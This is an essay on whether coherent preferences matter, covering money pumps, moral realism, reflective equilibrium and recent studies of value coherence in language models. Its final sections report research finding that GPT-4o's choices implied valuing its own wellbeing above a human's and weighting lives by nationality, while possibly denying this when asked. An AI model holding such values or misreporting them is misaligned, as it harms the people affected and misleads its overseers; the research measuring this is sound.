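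Perhaps coherence matters because it helps us get something else, such as control over our own lives or the ability to make sense to other people. But a person with a few cyclic preferences may run their life well enough, and it isn't obvious that everyone has a reason to make sense to others.

According to Kolodny, coherence seems important because of how things look to the person concerned. If Ava believes she has conclusive reasons to do something but doesn't intend to do it, then from her point of view she is ignoring those reasons, even though they don't exist. This explains the pressure Ava feels, but not what is wrong with the professor, who may have no beliefs about what he has reason to prefer.

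Broome separates what rationality requires from what we have reason to do. Suppose Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know about the salmonella, so eating it isn't irrational. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on a person's state of mind, while reasons can depend on facts outside it. This leaves open whether we ought to do what rationality requires, just as we can ask whether we ought to follow the rules of a club. Daoust (2020) reports that Broome is convinced that we ought to be consistent but can't find a satisfactory argument for it.

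Worsnip thinks people have been wrong to look for a single reason to be coherent in general. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) explain in *Notes to Structural Rationality* that it is enough if there is always some reason against each particular response that structural rationality forbids.

Worsnip also has an account of incoherence that bears on people who claim not to mind it. He thinks attitudes are incoherent if part of having them is being disposed to give one up when we see clearly that we have them all. If someone saw clearly that they believed both that it was raining and that it wasn't, and felt no pressure to change their mind, we would doubt that they really had both beliefs. Cyclic preferences fit this account less clearly. Most people in the Ohio experiment corrected theirs, but others have knowingly kept cyclic preferences to avoid regret, and it would be odd to deny that they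 had those preferences.

Benjamin Kiesewetter argues more directly that an incoherent person must be responding badly to reasons somewhere. Evidence can't support both a statement and its negation, so someone who believes both has at least one belief they already have reason to drop. We could say the same about the professor if reasons for preference couldn't run in a circle, but Rachels and Temkin think they can. Reasons may also permit more than one preference. If rank and salary don't settle how to compare the jobs, each of the professor's preferences may be permissible by itself.

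This answer will also appeal less to people who don't believe in moral facts. If such facts exist, a conflict between our moral judgements shows that at least one is false. Carlsmith points out that people who reject moral facts can't explain the search for coherent principles this way, because they don't think the principles describe anything.

### What the Tortoise refused to accept

Suppose someone did find a reason for everyone to be coherent. It would still be only one more thing to believe, and Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why that might not help. Achilles wants the Tortoise to draw a conclusion from two statements:

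1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
2. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true, then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this as well, but still not the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth, that if the first three are true, then so is the conclusion, and months later he is still writing down statements.

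A tortoise with the professor's preferences could agree that they would lead him to pay and get nothing in return, and that any such preferences are irrational, without concluding that his own are. He could also agree that everyone has a reason to be coherent, and still not change his preferences. Adding premises doesn't help, because he already accepts enough of them and still has to draw the conclusion himself.

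That doesn't mean he has found a flaw in the argument. The two sides of the triangle are equal whether or not he admits it. Refusing doesn't give him more freedom. Someone who decides both to buy the suit and not to buy it still does only one, though Carlsmith notes that some people talk as if not caring about consistency would let them have everything they want. Carlsmith concedes in a second essay that if a person says "whatever" to everything, there is eventually nothing left to discuss.

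Hardly anyone is like this. Alexander certainly isn't, because he refuses to leave World A precisely because he can see where the steps lead.

### Appealing to what people care about

Most people who don't mind being incoherent still mind some of its effects. Pointing out the missing $60 may be enough for the professor. Carlsmith gives an example in which nobody loses money. Someone makes the three judgements of the mere addition paradox, one a day from Monday to Wednesday, with barely happy lizards as the extra population. On Thursday they insist that their preferences are never circular.

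At least one of the four answers must be false. This can matter later if the person mocks other people's views about future generations for having absurd implications. They think their own view has no such implications, but nobody could have the view they describe. Someone who wants their beliefs to be true has a reason to work out which answers are false, even if nobody ever tries to exploit them.

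Noticing an inconsistency can also show people that they aren't who they thought they were. Carlsmith imagines a slave owner who helps write a declaration that all men are created equal. Logic alone doesn't require him to free his slaves, since he could withdraw the declaration instead. But if he meant what he wrote, he has a reason to free them that he can recognise as his own.

In another example, someone eating pork chops hears about a man who keeps his dog for months in a crate too small for it to roll over in, and is horrified. Then they remember that farms treat pigs in much the same way. They may discover that they care about the pigs too but had never made the connection. If they feel nothing for the pigs, they can try to find out why. Perhaps they care about dogs because of their soft fur. But if they would be just as horrified by a hippo in a crate, that can't be the explanation.

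Some people simply want to be consistent. Nate Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, says he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. If consistency is only one desire among many, it is unclear why it should outweigh a strong wish not to replace utopia with lizards. He would rather appeal to people's desire to understand what they are doing and choose it deliberately, but he admits that someone might lack this desire too.

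Under Gilboa's test, a choice is irrational for a person who would want to change it once someone explained what was wrong with it, so rationality depends on the person. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* (2001), he and the economist David Schmeidler add that the explanation must not give the person any new information. A gambler who regrets a bet because the horse lost has learned something new, so the regret doesn't show that the bet was irrational. But if the professor already knew what the dean would offer, and an explanation of where the trades lead makes him wish he had refused, then accepting was irrational for him.

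By this standard, Alexander's choice is rational for him, because he has seen the argument and still prefers World A. In *Puzzles for Some*, the writer promises to reconsider if anyone demonstrates an incoherence, but says that nobody has yet. The standard also rates the Tortoise as highly rational because no analysis could make him regret anything, which seems suspicious.

In a 2010 paper with Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguished two standards. A choice is *subjectively* rational if other people can't convince the person that it is wrong, and *objectively* rational if the person can convince other people that it is right. A stubborn enough professor could meet the subjective standard by rejecting every objection, but he would find it much harder to convince anyone else that he was right to pay $60 for a job he already had.

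## What can coherence not tell us about a value system?

Coherence can't show whether someone's values are good, because a person with perfectly consistent preferences can want terrible things. It also can't determine which judgement someone should give up when their judgements conflict. Even deciding whether two preferences conflict requires a view about which differences between outcomes are worth caring about.

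### Coherent cruelty

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. If he ranks prospects by their expected amount of suffering, he satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory, at least when each prospect has finitely many outcomes. The money pumps against people who violate those axioms then won't work on him.

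Every coherent set of preferences has an equally coherent opposite. If a function u represents a kind person's preferences, then −u represents the exact reverse of those preferences. The reversed preferences are still complete and transitive and still satisfy independence and continuity, so these axioms give no grounds for favouring the kind person's preferences. Ex ante Pareto does rule out the reversed preferences, since it counts making people better off as an improvement, but it is a moral premise that someone with those preferences would reject.

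In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a mildly painful one on the Wednesday, even though he has no false beliefs about what either would feel like. Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational, because agony is no less bad on a Tuesday.

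Whether the man is coherent depends on what happens when Tuesday comes, which Sharon Street discusses in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets his choice. Street thinks his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war, as the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains.

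An exploiter could profit from that conflict. Suppose the man has booked the Tuesday operation. On Monday, a clerk asks for $1 to leave the booking alone. If he refuses, the clerk will let him switch to Wednesday's operation after midnight, and he knows he would switch. On Monday he still prefers Tuesday's agony, so he pays for a booking he could have kept for free. But Gustafsson's money pumps hold preferences fixed throughout, while this scheme depends on the man's preference changing between Monday and Tuesday.

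If instead his attitude never changes, the clerk can't exploit him. On Tuesday he hates how the operation feels, but he still thinks he chose well because the operation is on a Tuesday.

Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends ultimately on their own values. On her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, and a perfectly coherent man with the attitude Parfit described might have no reason to avoid agony on a Tuesday. She argues that these characters seem absurd partly because we haven't imagined them fully. We picture an ordinary person with one odd wish, but someone who held that wish coherently would be as unfamiliar as a visitor from another planet. She can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, because our reasons come from our own values.

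Moral realists such as Parfit reply that some things matter whatever anyone wants. The man has a reason to avoid the agony because of what it would be like, even if he doesn't care. This lets a realist say that Caligula is making a mistake, while Street can say only that he values different things. But the realist can't show this by finding a conflict among Caligula's attitudes. The case against him has to start from the badness of suffering, which most people find at least as obvious as any premise in a money-pump argument.

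### How finely may we describe an outcome?

The professor could claim that his preferences are coherent too. He prefers A− to B, but he might say he prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A". If that is a different outcome from A−, he can refuse the dean's opening offer in the Upfront Money Pump without going against his preferences.

But as Broome pointed out when discussing Maurice, a rule against cyclic preferences would then rule nothing out. A man who spent all day paying to swap the same three contracts could say that each contract was a new outcome every time, because it followed a different series of trades.

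In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson similarly proposes that we should treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between them.

Suppose Maurice is choosing between Rome, mountaineering and staying at home. He says that staying at home when Rome is the only alternative is a separate outcome, and that he prefers mountaineering to it. No exploiter can test this preference, because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome isn't the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about being a coward, but not about the alternative itself, so the outcome is just "staying at home without being a coward". Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps after coming back from a much harder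 climb. If his preferences still ran in a circle, someone could exploit them.

To use the principle against the professor, Gustafsson has to argue that it is irrational to mind being money-pumped for its own sake. The argument is fairly persuasive in the standard pump. When the dean offers A− for B, the professor can no longer have A for free, so the lost chance is a sunk cost.

The Upfront Money Pump is harder, because the professor could still keep A when he hears the opening offer. Gustafsson answers that the professor can foresee that he won't keep it, so he should regard A as already lost and has no reason to mind paying for it. But many people mind being cheated and will give up something they want in order to avoid it, and it isn't obvious that they are confused.

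Gustafsson acknowledges that he places a substantive limit on what people may prefer, which a purely formal theory wouldn't do. Such limits can also change who counts as coherent. Suppose we decide that nobody may rationally care which day of the week a pain falls on. Parfit's man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. If we leave out the days, he prefers agony to mild pain and mild pain to agony. He now counts as inconsistent, but only because we decided that the day doesn't matter, and he would dispute that.

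Caligula wants other people to suffer but presumably doesn't want to suffer himself. We could call these preferences incoherent by deciding that it can't matter *who* suffers, but that would turn a moral argument for impartiality into a rule about describing outcomes. A mother who cares whether her children had a fair chance would still pass the coherence test, because most of us think fairness is worth caring about. So we have to decide which concerns are reasonable before we can apply the test.

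### A function for every behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related point about utility functions. Take any agent whose behaviour we can describe completely. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be something the agent could do next, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

An agent's behaviour maximises a function that awards a point for whatever the agent does at each step. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of a function that rewards those twitches. The professor who pays the dean $60 maximises a function that awards him a point for every bribe.

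Shah's function attaches value to whole histories, including offers the agent has turned down, so it can value the same egg differently in different situations. It can therefore represent the collector's choices, even though no single function of eggs, albums and dollars could.

Shah was responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because they will be coherent. If a twitching robot is coherent, then being coherent doesn't imply pursuing goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals. This is plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently, since removing the conflicts would make it more effective. A robot that cares only about twitching has no such conflicts.

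*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes that only final outcomes have value, not the steps leading to them, and identifies this assumption as what gives coherence some content. If we could reward each step in any way, any behaviour would be optimal for some set of rewards. We can therefore show that an agent is inconsistent only after restricting what it might value.

### Three claims that can't all be true

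Even when everyone agrees that some judgements conflict, they may disagree about which one to give up. Peter Singer's famous comparison between a drowning child and distant poverty can be put as three claims:

1. It would be wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save your $5,000 watch.
2. It isn't wrong to spend $5,000 on a holiday when giving it to charity would save a distant child's life.
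3. There is no morally important difference between these choices.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. There are therefore three ways to repair the conflict:

| Claim given up | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1 | You may let the child drown and keep the watch |
| 2 | You must give up the holiday, and perhaps the next one too |
| 3 | Something must explain the difference, such as distance or the number of other people who could help |

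Singer gives up the second claim. Many people would rather give up the third, but then they have to apply their explanation to other cases. If distance is what matters, it is also permissible to refuse to press a button that would ruin their watch but save a child drowning on another continent. A miser could give up the first claim and be just as consistent as Singer.

The professor is in the same position. If he reverses his preference between A and B, his new ranking is B, C, A. If he reverses the one between B and C, it is C, A, B, and if he reverses the one between C and A, it is A, B, C. Each repair puts a different job first, so even if the money-pump argument convinces him that his preferences are irrational, it won't help him choose a job.

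Alexander could keep the preferences he is surest of. John Rawls recommended something similar for moral views in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We compare our judgements about cases with general principles, revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until they fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. This method lets a judgement about a case override a principle, as when Alexander refuses to leave World A, but it also allows the reverse.

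Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles our prejudices. If Caligula is certain that cruelty is good, he will reject every principle that condemns it. Two people with different starting points could both reach equilibrium and still disagree about nearly everything.

Rawls tried to limit the problem by starting only from considered judgements, roughly those we make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake in the answer. Norman Daniels later argued that we should also bring in what we know about people, society and the origins of moral beliefs. This helps when a judgement has a suspicious source. For example, someone who learns that their view of a case depends on which option they heard first has a reason to distrust it. But Caligula might be calm, well informed and unmoved by learning where his tastes came from.

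Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that every method has to start from some moral judgements, because a critic who discards them all has nothing left to test a principle against. I think that answers critics who demand a better method, but prejudices that have been made coherent are still no more reliable than they were at the start.

Perhaps some conflicts don't need repairing. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that it can be appropriate to have inconsistent desires and leave them unresolved. A woman might want her dying father to live longer and also want his suffering to be over, although she can't have both. Losing either desire might make her feelings fit the situation less well. This is harder to say about the three claims, since at least one of them is false if moral claims can be true or false at all.

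### Testing language models

Researchers have recently looked for coherent values in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models can answer far more questions than a person would be willing to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose the outcome they preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

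They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other. If the formula predicts choices the researchers didn't use to fit it, a single ranking explains the model's answers well.

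The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, 25% of the sets would form cycles.

Some of these coherent values were objectionable. The choices of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues proposed replacing such values with the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, rather than treating their coherence as a reason to respect them.

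Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" also hides preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but we can't tell whether an even split means indifference or a gap unless we slightly improve one option and ask again.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options, but to test consistency rather than to look for gaps. They took 100 of the same outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. A model passed the test for a given alternative if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

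Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, passed 80.1% of the time. Yet when asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, models picked the better one about 97% of the time. The pass mark is strict, since a model fails if it chooses a better version 9 times out of 20 instead of 10. Even so, the results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with size, because the middle-sized model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family did better than the largest. Letting these models reason before answering raised their pass rates by 17 to 33 percentage points.

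### Do the averages hide disagreement?

A model's answers can look more orderly when combined than they are in any one set of questions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or a physical injury. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity with the options in both orders.

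Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, but the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 of them. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to nearly the least bad.

But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a neat ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Those average rankings didn't match any of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so some of the coherence they found may come from averaging too. Averaging is a sensible way to cancel out a bias towards the first option, but it is less helpful for predicting what answer a user will get, since the user asks once, in one order. The new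 study may also understate what models can do, because it recorded their answers before any reasoning.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that a model's choices may combine several consistent rankings. They asked seven models which person a runaway car should hit. One chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across their tests, they found more inconsistency than a single ranking with random noise could explain, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better.

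A circle could then arise as it did for the committed democrat, from rankings that are each orderly. But the same method needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe one model's answers about which American cities have more people. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so several rankings in a model's answers need not reflect several sets of values.

A model's preferences can also change with the job it is given. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that deployment context affects how a model ranks countries.

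### Does a consistent ranking guide behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that models can answer consistently. In seven models, the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other pieces for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won.

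Other models judged the results without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the piece written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging a model to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work.

Mazeika and colleagues had found some connection between models' preferences and their behaviour. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a model can name its favourite outcome without working any harder to bring it about. Together they show why we can't predict what a system will do just from the coherence of its answers.

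### What coherence does rule out

Once we agree how to describe the outcomes, coherence is a demanding requirement. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of strict preference between them. Only 3,628,800 of these, about one in ten million, contain no cycle. These include every possible ranking of the ten outcomes, so the exact opposite of any coherent ranking is also coherent.

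Coherence can also expose waste without settling what is valuable. Suppose a government says it wants to save as many lives as possible. It spends $10 million for each life it saves on the railways, but could save lives on the roads for $1 million each. Moving $10 million from rail to road would lose one life and save ten. Officials could defend the current spending by saying that they care about something else, such as protecting passengers who can't control the risk, but they can't defend it as the best way to save lives. The same kind of criticism would apply to Caligula if he wanted to cause as much suffering as possible and paid more to cause less of it.

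Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. That denial conflicts with choices that trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model's developers can see the conflict without a theory of what a life is worth, but they would need a view on that to decide whether to correct the choices or the denial.
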